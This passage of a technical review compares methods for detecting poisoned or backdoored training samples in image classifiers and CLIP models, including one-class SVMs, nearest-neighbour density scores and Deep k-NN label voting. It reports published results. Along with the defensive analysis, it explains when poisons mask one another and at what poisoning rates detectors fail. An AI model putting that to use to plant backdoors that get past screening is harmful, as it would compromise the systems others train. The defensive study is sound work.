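The first result came from poor ranking, not from the cap set by ν. Each trial had 50 poisons in a class of about 5,000 images, so the boundary could have excluded roughly 50 samples, enough for every poison. On average, it excluded 10 or 11 poisons, and most of the samples it excluded were clean.

The SVMs removed 7.1% of the clean images, far more than ν = 0.01 should allow, and Peri and colleagues don't explain why. Rounding error may be the cause. With only about 50 images per class, νn is about half a sample, so no image should be strictly outside the boundary. The support vectors then lie exactly on the boundary, where a tiny numerical error can put some of them on the wrong side.

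### Fitting on trusted data

These problems change if the defender fits the detector to a clean reference set. In the one-dimensional example, a one-class SVM fitted to 100 clean samples would have its boundary near −2.5 and 2.5, and all 500 poisons at 10 would fall outside it. ν now caps only the number of trusted samples outside the boundary, so it roughly sets the false positive rate and no longer limits how many poisons the defender can flag. The poisons also can't mask one another, because the detector wasn't fitted to them.

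The defender needs a source of trusted samples that cover the clean data well. If the reference set for "car" has no convertibles, the detector may flag clean pictures of convertibles as poisoned. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024) similarly assumes that a defender screening a training set has a few clean samples from the same distribution as the rest of the clean data.

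A group at New York University ran the most detailed experiments with novelty detectors of this kind, for a user who receives a trained network that may contain a backdoor and wants to reject triggered inputs at test time. The detection rates below are therefore shares of triggered test inputs, not of poisoned training samples.

#### Thousands of clean samples

In 2020, Fu and colleagues published a two-part detector that starts with a novelty detector, which reduces each feature vector to three measures of its length. For each class, it fits a local outlier factor, a score that compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. The novelty detector flags an input only if the input appears novel relative to every class.

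Used alone on 11 backdoored networks, the novelty detector missed less than 1% of triggered inputs on three, 34% on one and at least 94% on the other seven. It caught a trigger square that moved around on traffic signs, but missed every face wearing the trigger sunglasses. It probably missed so many inputs because the three numbers don't capture the direction of the feature vector, so a triggered input can pass if its vector has an ordinary length, even if that vector points in an unusual direction.

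The second part compares the suspect network's label with that of a new classifier trained on the clean samples. With both parts in use, the share of missed inputs fell to about 10% or less for every trigger except a photo filter, where it was 79%. Together, they also wrongly rejected between 3% and 12% of clean inputs.

The pair also needed plenty of trusted data. For a two-shape trigger on CIFAR-10, halving the clean set from 5,000 images to 2,500 raised the ASR after filtering from 0.1% to 37.6%. For a moving-square trigger, it made almost no difference.

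#### Ten clean samples per class

In their 2022 paper, Fu and colleagues tried to manage with less. Their score needs no training. Let μ be the mean of the clean feature vectors, r_B the greatest length a vector can have, and F(r) the share of clean vectors with length at most r. The score of an input with feature vector z is

1 − ‖z − μ‖ / (2r_B) − max over r of [(r_B − r) / (2r_B)] · |1{‖z‖ ≤ r} − F(r)|,

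where 1{‖z‖ ≤ r} is 1 if z has length at most r and 0 otherwise. The second term lowers the score of inputs far from the clean mean, and the third lowers it for inputs of unusual length. The whole expression is an upper bound on how much two distributions overlap, with a single input standing in for one of them. A low value marks the input as suspicious.

With 10 clean samples per class, the one-class SVM had an average AUC of 96.68% over a range of triggers. Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the clean mean while allowing for how the features vary together, averaged 75.94%. It requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from so few samples and may not exist.

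Some caution is needed with the comparison, because the paper's results for another rival, GEM, contradict each other. The paper reports a TPR of 91.57% at an FPR of 5%, but an AUC of 58.08%. A detector that catches 91.57% of triggered inputs at a 5% FPR must have an AUC of at least 87%, because its TPR cannot fall as the threshold loosens.

The paper doesn't test a one-class SVM on backdoors, but it includes a support vector machine in a general comparison on 100 small datasets. The SVM's average AUC was 69.4%, compared with 81.1% for a single Gaussian fitted to the normal data.

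#### Thirty clean samples in total

In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), from the same group, did use one-class SVMs on backdoors. They assumed that the user can see only the network's output labels and has 30 clean samples in total. Without access to the features, they measured how strongly parts of an input control the output.

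For example, they cut out the centre of the input, pasted it into each of the 30 clean images and counted how often the network gave the resulting image the same label as the original input. The labels should match nearly every time if the pasted piece contains a trigger, but will usually differ if it comes from an ordinary photograph. Three more measurements use other versions of this pasting test, and a fifth adds random noise to the input. They repeated each measurement with 16 region sizes or noise levels.

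A novelty detector for each measurement then compared the 16 numbers with those from the clean samples, and a sixth detector combined the five results. When all six were one-class SVMs, the AUC ranged from 92.8% to 97.3% over 15 triggers, compared with 92.4% to 99.2% for local outlier factors. The two kinds did about equally well, so the measurements probably mattered more than the choice of detector. The small number of dimensions may also have helped, since Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results of Mahalanobis distance in their tests to having so few clean samples for such long feature vectors.

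These figures also show why the ranking and the boundary need to be assessed separately. The 2023 study kept scikit-learn's default settings. If that included ν = 0.5 for the one-class SVMs, the fitted boundaries could have excluded up to half of the clean samples without affecting the AUC. With a threshold chosen using another 100 clean samples, the version with local outlier factors had a TPR of 87% to 100% and an FPR of 0.8% to 11.2%. Both were worst for a trigger that subtly warps CIFAR-10 images.

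A defender could apply the same tests to a training set by training a network on the suspect data and then checking each training sample as if it were a new input. This would be harder than in the 2023 experiments, where half of the test inputs carried triggers and the attacker had added triggers to copies of 15% of the clean training images in each class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would have a precision of about 15%. The network would also have trained on the samples it was helping to judge, and might have memorised some of their labels. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 study measured how this affects the scores.

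## Distance to nearest neighbours and local density

A one-class SVM describes a whole class with one boundary, and a large group of poisons can shift that boundary towards itself. Nearest-neighbour methods instead score each sample using only the few samples closest to it in feature space. They assume that a poisoned sample has few close neighbours. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from Huang and colleagues' CLIP experiments, mentioned above.

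### The k-distance

A sample's k-distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. If its three nearest neighbours are 2, 5 and 6 units away, its k-distance for k = 3 is 6. In d dimensions, a ball whose radius r is the k-distance encloses k of the n samples and has a volume of c·r^d, where c is a constant. The density around the sample is therefore roughly k / (n·c·r^d), so a large k-distance means a sparse neighbourhood.

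Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the k-distance on ordinary out-of-distribution detection. They scaled each feature vector to length 1, measured the distance from a test image to its k-th nearest training image, and set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and k = 50, the average AUC over five sets of out-of-distribution images was 97.93%. On the same features, the local outlier factor (defined below) reached 93.47% and a one-class SVM 65.16%.

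On ImageNet, the share of foreign images that the detector missed fell by 61 percentage points when the feature vectors were scaled to the same length. Normal images tend to have longer feature vectors than foreign ones, so without scaling, two normal images can be far apart simply because their vectors are long.

The score worked better on images that differed more from the clean data. At the 95% threshold, the detector missed 2.4% of the house numbers but 38.8% of the images from CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs of other kinds of object. A CIFAR-10 image with a trigger on it may be even closer to the clean data.

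Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on the k-distance can reproduce the decisions of an optimal Bayesian classifier that uses estimated densities. They assume that foreign samples are equally likely to appear anywhere that normal data are rare. Backdoor poisons share a trigger, so they don't spread evenly across those regions. In these tests, every neighbour came from clean training data, which most defenders lack.

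### Comparing a sample with its neighbours

The k-distance applies one threshold to the whole dataset, although some kinds of clean image vary more than others. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues proposed in *LOF* (2000) to compare each sample's density with the density around its neighbours. Their example has a loose group of 400 points, a tight group of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight group. The stray point is clearly an outlier, but any distance threshold strict enough to catch it would also catch points in the loose group.

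The local outlier factor (LOF) starts from the reachability distance from a point p to a neighbour o, which is the larger of the distance between them and o's k-distance (the distance from o to its k-th nearest neighbour). This smooths out random variation among very close points. The local density at p is 1 divided by the average reachability distance to its k neighbours, and LOF is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density at p. Points deep inside a group score about 1, however tight or loose the group is.

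The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) drops the reachability distance and uses the k-distance directly. ELKI's *Class SimplifiedLOF*, part of the documentation of a data-mining library, credits it to Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel. For a sample q with nearest neighbours N_k(q),

SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o), summed over the neighbours o in N_k(q).

An example on a line shows the difference. Five clean samples sit close together at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and five more are spread out at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140. One poisoned sample sits at 9, and k is 2. The poisoned sample's two nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its k-distance is 6. Those neighbours have k-distances of 2 and 1, so its SLOF is (6/2 + 6/1) / 2 = 4.5.

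| Sample | k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Poison at 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Middle of the tight group (2) | 1 | 1 |
| End of the tight group (0) | 2 | 2 |
| Middle of the loose group (120) | 10 | 1 |
| End of the loose group (100) | 20 | 2 |

By k-distance, all five samples in the loose group look more suspicious than the poison. By SLOF, the poison comes first.

### Allowing for dimension

SLOF still gives a given ratio of distances the same weight everywhere. In one dimension, a point whose k-distance is 1.2 times that of its neighbours has a local density lower by a factor of 1.2. In ten dimensions, the same ratio means a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2, because volume grows with the tenth power of radius. Feature vectors may have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the data near any one point usually vary in far fewer directions, and the number of directions differs from place to place.

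Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates it by how quickly new neighbours appear as the radius grows. The usual estimate, which Huang and colleagues also use, is

LID(q) = 1 / [ −(1/k) Σ log( d(q, o) / k-dist(q) ) ],

where d(q, o) is the distance from q to neighbour o. If four neighbours are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units away, the estimate is about 1.7. If they are 9, 9.5, 9.8 and 10 units away, it is about 23. The second pattern is what a sample would see if it were looking at a distant group from outside, so a high LID can itself serve as an outlier score. But LID depends only on the proportions between the distances. A sample whose neighbours are all ten times further away gets the same value if the proportions are the same.

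Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, combined the two ideas. Their score, DAO, raises each ratio in SLOF to the power of the neighbour's LID:

DAO(q) = (1/k) Σ [ k-dist(q) / k-dist(o) ]^LID(o).

SLOF is the special case of DAO where the dimension is 1 everywhere. Anderberg and colleagues point out that this assumption has no theoretical justification. They tested the scores on artificial data with two groups of points, one of which was always 8-dimensional. When the other group also had 8 dimensions, the k-distance, LOF, SLOF and DAO did equally well. Each dimension of difference between the groups put the k-distance's AUC almost one more percentage point behind DAO's, because the k-distance tends to flag points from the higher-dimensional group whether or not they are outliers.

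On 393 real datasets, DAO's lead also tended to grow with the variation in dimension, but the correlations were weak, between 0.14 and 0.34. The comparison used the k that gave each method its best AUC. A defender can't choose k this way without already knowing which samples are poisoned.

### When poisons become each other's neighbours

All of these scores are vulnerable to masking. For the k-distance, this happens when more than k poisons nearly coincide. The k-th nearest neighbour of each is then another poison, so each poison has a tiny k-distance.

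Adding more poisons to the example above shows this happening at k = 2:

| Poisons | k-distance of the poisons | SLOF of the poisons |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 9 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Two, at 9 and 9.1 | 5 to 5.1 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Three, at 9, 9.1 and 9.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

With three poisons, the k-distance ranks them as the most normal samples in the dataset. SLOF fails with only two. It gives them lower outlier scores than the clean samples at the ends of the groups, because one of each poison's two neighbours is the other poison, which is just as isolated. At a larger k, one extra poison would affect the average much less.

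Breunig and colleagues describe the same effect in data with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The group of 10 stood out when k was between 10 and 35. The group of 35 stood out only from k = 45, because its points' neighbourhoods expanded to include the group of 10 before they reached the group of 500. So k may have to exceed the combined size of several nearby groups of poisons. Breunig and colleagues suggest scoring each point at a range of values of k and keeping its highest score, but the defender has to guess the size of the largest poisoned group to set the upper end of the range.

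Exact copies are also a problem because a point with at least k copies has a k-distance of zero and an infinite density. Breunig and colleagues propose counting only neighbours at distinct positions. This would expose an image that an attacker repeats many times, but not different photographs with the same trigger, because their feature vectors differ slightly and so count as distinct positions.

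### Scoring in random batches

If the about 230 poisons in Huang and colleagues' dataset at a poisoning rate of 0.01% nearly coincided in feature space, a search of the full dataset with k = 16 would miss all of them. Their software avoids this by scoring samples in random batches. Each sample's neighbours come only from its own batch, according to Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the software's documentation. Most poisons are therefore in a batch with no other poisons.

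For a batch of 1,024 samples and k = 16, the numbers work out as follows.

| Poisoning rate | Average number of poisons per batch | Chance that a poison shares its batch with at least 16 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 1 | Practically none |
| 1% | 10 | About 6% |
| 10% | 102 | Practically certain |

Masking becomes likely when the poisoning rate passes k divided by the batch size, here about 1.6%. The defender could get the same protection from the full dataset by raising k to about 36,000, or 1.6% of its 2.3 million pairs, but using batches requires about 2,200 times fewer distance calculations.

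A batch represents the clean data less accurately than the full dataset, but the loss seems small. When Sun and colleagues searched a random 1% of ImageNet rather than all of it, and reduced k proportionally from 1,000 to 10, the share of foreign images they missed rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%. The documentation recommends batches as large as possible. For a fixed k, though, a larger batch also contains more poisons, so doubling the batch size halves the poisoning rate at which masking begins.

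### The CLIP experiments

Huang and colleagues tested these scores on CLIP models trained on CC3M, a web collection of captioned images, using either a convolutional image encoder (ResNet-50) or a transformer (ViT-B/16). For most attacks, they added a trigger to some images and replaced those images' captions with ones about the target, such as "banana". The triggers were a 16 × 16 pixel patch, a faint overlay of Hello Kitty, a wave pattern, a photo filter, a slight warping of the image, and BLTO, which is produced by optimisation.

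Two more attacks combined the patch, the filter and the warp, with either one target for all three or several. The clean-label attack added the patch only to images whose captions already mentioned the target. The last attack was triggerless and paired one chosen image with captions containing the word "banana".

The lowest poisoning rate found to work reliably was 0.01% for the triggerless attack and for the patch on ResNet-50, 0.07% for the clean-label attack, and 0.1% for the rest, including the patch on ViT-B/16. All figures in the table are percentages, and the columns for the three scores give the AUC.

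| Attack | ResNet-50: ASR | k-distance | DAO | LID | ViT-B/16: ASR | k-distance | DAO | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.29 | 99.8 | 98.48 | 95.27 | 45.36 |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0 | 96.75 | 97.06 | 88.23 | 19.0 | 69.22 | 70.82 | 70.28 |
| Photo filter | 78.7 | 99.51 | 99.62 | 61.07 | 41.4 | 99.06 | 96.83 | 25.52 |
| Warp | 83.8 | 99.82 | 99.85 | 57.07 | 12.2 | 98.45 | 95.59 | 38.65 |
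| Faint overlay | 75.9 | 99.82 | 99.88 | 54.94 | 95.8 | 99.68 | 84.50 | 12.92 |
| Wave pattern | 67.3 | 99.67 | 99.69 | 54.03 | 82.9 | 99.33 | 96.06 | 17.60 |
| BLTO | 98.3 | 99.85 | 99.86 | 43.04 | 13.2 | 91.24 | 94.34 | 88.84 |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5 | 99.59 | 99.67 | 94.87 | 28.5 | 95.50 | 96.61 | 73.16 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 98.50 | 98.76 | 97.11 | 36.2 | 78.28 | 86.81 | 77.92 |
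| Triggerless, one image | 100.0 | 99.96 | 99.96 | 80.60 | 100.0 | 95.71 | 98.16 | 79.00 |

On ResNet-50, the k-distance and DAO ranked the poisons almost perfectly in every attack, and SLOF's results were within 0.1 points of DAO's. Results varied more on ViT-B/16. The clean-label attack, which that encoder had hardly learned, was hard to detect with any of the scores. Huang and colleagues suggest that a defender who wants to train a different encoder can still use ResNet-50 to clean the data first.

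On ViT-B/16, plain k-distance beat the more elaborate DAO score in five of the ten attacks, including by 15 points on the faint overlay, and DAO did better in the other five. A poisoned sample can be far from all the others and still get a modest DAO score if its neighbours are also in sparse regions, though it isn't clear that this happened here.

#### Why LID failed

LID did very well against the patch on ResNet-50 but little better than chance against most of the other triggers. On ViT-B/16, its AUC fell as low as 12.92%, so it usually ranked the poisoned images as more normal than the clean ones. A defender who knew this could reverse the ranking, but that would worsen detection of the clean-label and multi-trigger attacks.

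Near-copies within a batch are a plausible cause. Suppose a poisoned sample has 16 neighbours, the furthest at the k-distance and the other 15 at 95% of it. Its LID is about 21, which is high. Replacing one of the 15 with another poisoned sample at 1% of the k-distance lowers the LID to about 3. The k-distance stays the same, and would do so even if all 15 were replaced this way.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, about 64% of poisons would share a batch of 1,024 with at least one other poison, compared with about 10% at a rate of 0.01%. These estimates fit the ResNet-50 results fairly well. LID worked for the patch, at 0.01%, and failed for the five other single triggers, all at 0.1%. It also did better when the attacker divided the poisons among three triggers, which would leave fewer close copies of each.

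#### Other detectors

Huang and colleagues compared the local scores with four other detectors. Isolation forest, a general-purpose method, splits the data at random and flags samples that take few splits to isolate. ABL looks for samples with unusually low training loss. Cognitive Distillation searches for the part of an image that determines the model's output, and SafeCLIP was designed to protect CLIP during training. The averages below weight the ten attacks equally.

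| Detector | ResNet-50: average AUC (%) | ResNet-50: lowest | ViT-B/16: average AUC (%) | ViT-B/16: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-distance | 99.3 | 96.8 | 92.5 | 69.2 |
| SLOF | 99.4 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 71.5 |
| DAO | 99.4 | 97.1 | 91.5 | 70.8 |
| Isolation forest | 99.0 | 94.0 | 82.5 | 54.7 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 93.4 | 48.7 | 62.2 | 8.4 |
| LID | 73.0 | 43.0 | 52.9 | 12.9 |
| SafeCLIP | 72.7 | 46.4 | 72.3 | 44.2 |
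| ABL | 54.1 | 27.9 | 44.5 | 23.9 |

Isolation forest does not measure local density, yet on ResNet-50 it came within half a point of the best scores. The poisons there must have been far from nearly everything, so almost any sensible outlier score would have found them. On ViT-B/16, however, the local scores beat isolation forest by 9 to 10 points.

ABL was designed for classifiers, where a poisoned sample's loss tends to fall quickly. In CLIP training, the loss for a pair also depends on which other pairs are in the same batch, and Huang and colleagues think this noise may hide the signal. Cognitive Distillation did well on ResNet-50 except against the clean-label attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the unchanged, varied captions in that attack give the model a less uniform signal than the captions written for the other attacks.

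The local scores were also the fastest. Against their 15 minutes, ABL took 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation 11.2 hours on the same hardware.

### Retraining on the filtered data

Using ResNet-50 as the encoder, Huang and colleagues ranked the pairs by DAO, removed the top-scoring 10%, and retrained. They tested nine of the attacks, leaving out BLTO. In seven, the ASR fell to between 0% and 0.6%. It was still 9.6% for the photo filter and 15% for the attack that used three triggers with several targets.

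A problem can remain despite a near-perfect AUC, as with the photo filter attack. DAO's AUC for that attack was 99.62%, higher than the 97.06% for the clean-label attack, whose ASR fell to zero. AUC doesn't measure how many poisoned samples score below the cutoff or how many the attack needs to succeed.

The cut also removed about 230,000 pairs, of which at most about 2,300 were poisoned, so at least 99% of the removed pairs were clean. In further tests, removing 5% was enough for various triggers, which would halve the number of clean pairs lost.

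### A backdoor nobody planted

Huang and colleagues found the 798 birthday-cake pictures mentioned earlier by ranking the original CC3M images by DAO and looking through the top of the list by hand.

Batching probably explains how a picture with so many near-copies could rank as an outlier. Each copy has 797 close neighbours in the full dataset, so it would score as normal if the search with k = 16 covered the full dataset. But a random batch of 1,024 contains only about 0.35 copies on average, so most copies would have no other copy in the same batch.

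To recover the cake's trigger, Huang, Erfani and colleagues, in *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, searched for a pattern that would make a model match other images to the cake's caption. They tested the pattern by adding the caption as an extra class to ImageNet's 1,000 and putting the pattern on every validation image. A publicly released model assigned nearly 99% of those images to the cake class, and this share is the attack success rate (ASR).

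This is good evidence that the pattern controls the model, but weaker evidence that the repeated picture is responsible. An optimiser can often find a small pattern that forces a chosen output even in a model with no backdoor. Pasting the cake picture itself onto other images would be a more direct test.

### Higher poisoning rates

By the arithmetic above, batches of 1,024 should stop helping when between 1% and 2% of the samples are poisoned. But Huang and colleagues report that local outlier scores consistently identify poisoned samples at poisoning rates of up to 10%, while SafeCLIP was unreliable above 0.5% in its developers' tests.

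A clean reference set would reconcile the two. According to the software's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the default method assumes a low poisoning rate, and a small clean subset may be necessary otherwise. With such a subset, the detector looks for neighbours only among clean samples, so the poisons can't mask one another. The same is true of a one-class SVM fitted to trusted data. In the example with poisons at 9, 9.1 and 9.2, their k-distances to the clean samples alone are 6, 6.1 and 6.2, and each has an SLOF of at least 4.5.

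This remedy requires trusted data, and one of the method's main attractions is that the defender needs none. The trusted set could probably be small, since Sun and colleagues lost little by searching only 1% of ImageNet, but someone still has to verify it. Detection could also still work if the poisons don't coincide. The masking condition describes the worst case, and poisons made from different photographs may remain far enough apart for their k-distances to stay large.

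### What this means for ordinary classifiers

CLIP is a favourable case for these scores because its contrastive training pulls each image's features towards those of its own caption and pushes them away from those of the other captions in the batch. Clean images have widely varied captions, so their features spread out. The poisoned images share a trigger and have captions about one target, so training favours moving their features into a separate region. At a poisoning rate of 0.01% or 0.1%, a random batch contains too few poisoned images to make that region dense.

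Without the captions, contrastive training wouldn't be enough to make poisoned images stand out by k-distance. Huang, Li and colleagues showed, in their work on training without labels, that a network that learns only from images places each poisoned image near others of its true class, where its k-distance may be ordinary.

An ordinary classifier does train with labels, and in those same experiments the poisons formed a separate cluster when the network was trained with labels. But classifier experiments usually use a much larger share of poison, and many detectors examine one class at a time. In the experiment by Tran and colleagues with 500 poisons, a batch of 1,024 images from the whole training set would contain about 10 poisons, fewer than k = 16. A same-sized batch from the affected class would contain about 93. If those 93 formed a tight cluster, the k-distance would rank them among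 the most normal images in the class.

A defender could therefore score random batches from all classes together, or use a k larger than any plausible group of poisons. Huang and colleagues' tests don't support either option, because they covered only CLIP. The high AUCs may not hold for classifiers, just as ABL's poor results on CLIP are weak evidence of how well it works on the classifiers it was built for.

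The attacker also has some control over the poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues kept it as low as each attack allowed, and density scores work best at low rates. Filling the batches would be expensive at web scale, because a rate of 1.6% is about 160 times the share of a dataset that Carlini and colleagues could have controlled for $60. In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, 1.6% is only 800 images.

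## Voting by the labels of nearest neighbours

A k-distance depends on how far away a sample's neighbours are, not on their labels. Deep k-NN uses distance only to choose the neighbours, then checks whether the sample's label agrees with theirs. A sample can therefore fail the test even when its neighbours are close, or pass it when they are far away.

Peri and colleagues designed the filter for triggerless clean-label attacks. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify one particular photograph of a frog as a ship. The attacker takes ordinary pictures of ships, alters them slightly so that their feature vectors lie close to the frog's, and keeps their "ship" label. Training on these pictures shifts the model's decision boundary so that they fall on the ship side, and the frog falls there too. The attack also leaves several samples labelled "ship" among the frogs in feature space. To find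 this mismatch, the filter takes each sample's k nearest neighbours, whatever their labels, and counts each neighbour's label as one vote. It keeps the sample only if the sample's own label gets the most votes or ties for the most.

### How large k has to be

If n poisons lie among the frogs, each has at most n − 1 other poisons as neighbours. In the worst case, those are its nearest neighbours and vote "ship", while the remaining k − (n − 1) neighbours are frogs. The frogs win when k is greater than 2(n − 1). Peri and colleagues recommend a k greater than 2n, which adds a small margin. With five poisons, the worst case looks like this:

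| k | Votes for "ship" | Votes for "frog" | Result for the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Kept |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Kept, because of the tie |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | Removed |
| 11 | 4 | 7 | Removed |

This reasoning assumes that the other neighbours all have the same label. If the other seven neighbours at k = 11 were three frogs, two cats and two birds, "ship" would win with four votes and the poisoned sample would stay in the training set. Peri and colleagues did not see this happen, because their features grouped well by class and a neighbourhood usually contained only two labels.

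The defender doesn't know n, but can choose a k well above any plausible value. The clean data limits how large k can be, because a clean sample in a class of N has at most N − 1 neighbours with its own label. Once k reaches 2N − 1, a nearby class can supply N votes and win. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between N and 2N, where they found the best balance between catching poisons and keeping clean images. Test accuracy fell slightly above 2N and sharply above 4N.

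### Earlier votes to correct labels

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) had already used a similar vote to repair false labels in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. They considered an attacker who flips labels to raise a classifier's overall error. Their defence gives a sample the most common label among its k nearest neighbours if that label's share reaches a threshold η. They tested it with a linear classifier on three two-class problems, using 100 training samples for each. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 to 6.0, and relabelling brought it back to about its level before the attack. However, they chose k using 100 validation samples that the attacker could not alter.

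*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) uses the same kind of vote to find ordinary annotation mistakes, and concludes that a small k may work best when the features are imperfect. Finding poisoned samples probably requires a larger k, because they can cluster and vote for one another, while annotation mistakes are more likely to be scattered.

### The original experiments

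Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN on CIFAR-10 against two triggerless attacks. In feature collision, the attacker moves the poisons as close as possible to the target image in feature space. The researchers made 16 sets of 50 poisons and added each set to the full training data. In the convex polytope attack, the attacker instead surrounds the target with five poisons. The researchers made 102 of these sets and added each to a small dataset with 50 images per class.

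In both cases, the victim started with a network trained on clean data, used its features to filter the new data, and then fine-tuned the network on what remained. The value of k was 5,000 for feature collision and 50 for the convex polytope, about the size of one class in each case. The results include only sets of poisons that had succeeded without a defence.

| Defence | Feature collision: poisons removed (of 800) | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Convex polytope: poisons removed (of 510) | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
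|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Distance from class centroid | 395 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 | 9.1% | 99% |
| One-class SVM | 168 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
| Random removal | 84 | 10% | 12.5% | 47 | 10% | 33.2% |

Random removal stopped slightly more convex polytope attacks than the SVMs did. The attack uses only five poisons, and removing one or two can be enough to break it, so a defence can look useful even if it detects few of them. Peri and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small perturbations. It stopped 98.6% of the convex polytope attacks without removing any data, but test accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 93.9% for Deep k-NN.

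The centroid method removes the samples furthest from the mean of their class. Its near-perfect result on the convex polytope attack is probably partly due to the cutoff, because 9.1% of the clean images is about five images per class, and there were exactly five poisons.

#### Why the one-class SVM missed most of the poisons

Peri and colleagues don't explain the SVMs' poor results, but the reason may be that each class had its own SVM, whose boundary depended only on images with that label. The boundary for "ship" could reflect a poison's distance from the other ships, but not its closeness to frogs.

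Suppose that along one direction in feature space, most ships lie near 0, a few unusual ships lie at −5, and the frogs lie around 4. A poisoned sample at 4, labelled as a ship, is closer to the centre of the ship class than the unusual ships are, so filtering by distance from that centre would remove the unusual ships first. A vote among nearest neighbours would keep the unusual ships as long as their nearest neighbours were still ships, and would remove the poisoned sample because its neighbours would be frogs.

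Masking may also have contributed to the feature-collision result, because that attack puts 50 poisons near a single point. Poisons this close together are also nearly the same distance from the class centroid, so a cutoff on that distance would catch nearly all of a set or almost none of it. This fits the centroid method's record of catching about half of the poisons and stopping half of the attacks, but Peri and colleagues don't report results for individual sets.

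#### Small classes

The vote also depends on how many samples each class has. Peri and colleagues set k = 100 and shrank the frog class while keeping 50 images in every other class. The defence worked less well with fewer than about 35 frogs. With 35 frogs, a poison's 100 neighbours could include every frog and up to 49 images labelled "ship", which would outnumber the frogs.

The fix was to duplicate the frog images until that class also had 50. The frog images could then outvote even all 49 of the others. This restored near-perfect protection and raised test accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the frog class was very small.

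### When poisons outnumber the target's class

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, tested Deep k-NN against an attack that places the target near the centre of the poisons. The victim again had 50 images per class. The table gives averages over 50 target images and eight networks.

| k | 5 poisons: removed | ASR | 10 poisons: removed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
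| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
| 8 | 4.8 | 1.3% | 5.7 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 18 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

The formula above predicts that k must exceed 8 for five poisons and 18 for ten, and the attack stopped working at about those values. At the larger values of k, the filter removed 26 to 31 images in total, so at least two-thirds of the removed images were clean.

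No choice of k helps if the poisons greatly outnumber the target's class, because that class has too few samples to outvote them. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter in this case. The vote was also weaker when the target belonged to none of the training classes. With 25 poisons and k = 50, it stopped the attack completely for CIFAR-10 targets but left an ASR of 66% when the target was a photograph of a flower, because there was no large group of flowers near the poisons to outvote them.

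*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) reports a test of Deep k-NN with 50 clean images per class and 14% of the dataset, or about 70 images, poisoned. Among attacks that had succeeded without a defence, the average attack success rate after filtering was 8% for feature collision, 66% for Bullseye Polytope and 48% for gradient matching, which chooses perturbations so that training on the poisons moves the model's weights in the direction that misclassifies the target. The filter worked better with fewer poisons, which fits the explanation that at 14% the poisons outnumbered the clean images in the target's class.

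### Few poisons found, but few attacks left

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with all of CIFAR-10 and 500 poisons, so the poisons could not outnumber a class. They set k to the class size and varied how far the attacker could change each pixel, measured in brightness levels out of 255, with 20 trials per setting. For comparison, they discarded the 1,000 images ranked lowest by Meta-Sift, a method for selecting clean data.

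| Attack and pixel limit | ASR with no defence | Deep k-NN: poisons found (of 500) | ASR | Meta-Sift: poisons found (of 500) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 15% | 34 | 0% | 37 | 15% |
| Feature collision, 16 | 25% | 85 | 10% | 42 | 25% |
| Feature collision, 22 | 35% | 115 | 10% | 30 | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope, 8 | 100% | 65 | 20% | 70 | 25% |
| Bullseye Polytope, 16 | 100% | 176 | 0% | 84 | 35% |
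| Bullseye Polytope, 22 | 95% | 219 | 10% | 105 | 40% |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 75% | 19 | 10% | 24 | 20% |
| Gradient matching, 16 | 95% | 39 | 10% | 51 | 40% |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 100% | 56 | 5% | 59 | 60% |

Deep k-NN found between 4% and 44% of the poisons, far below the 99% or more in the original experiments. The pixel limits probably explain much of the difference. A poison that can change only slightly may never reach the target's part of feature space. Its neighbours are then images of its own class, so the vote does not flag it. In all three attacks, the filter found more poisons as the limit rose. It found the fewest in gradient matching, which is not directly designed to move the features. The filter also removed about 187 clean images in every setting, or less than 0.4% of the data.

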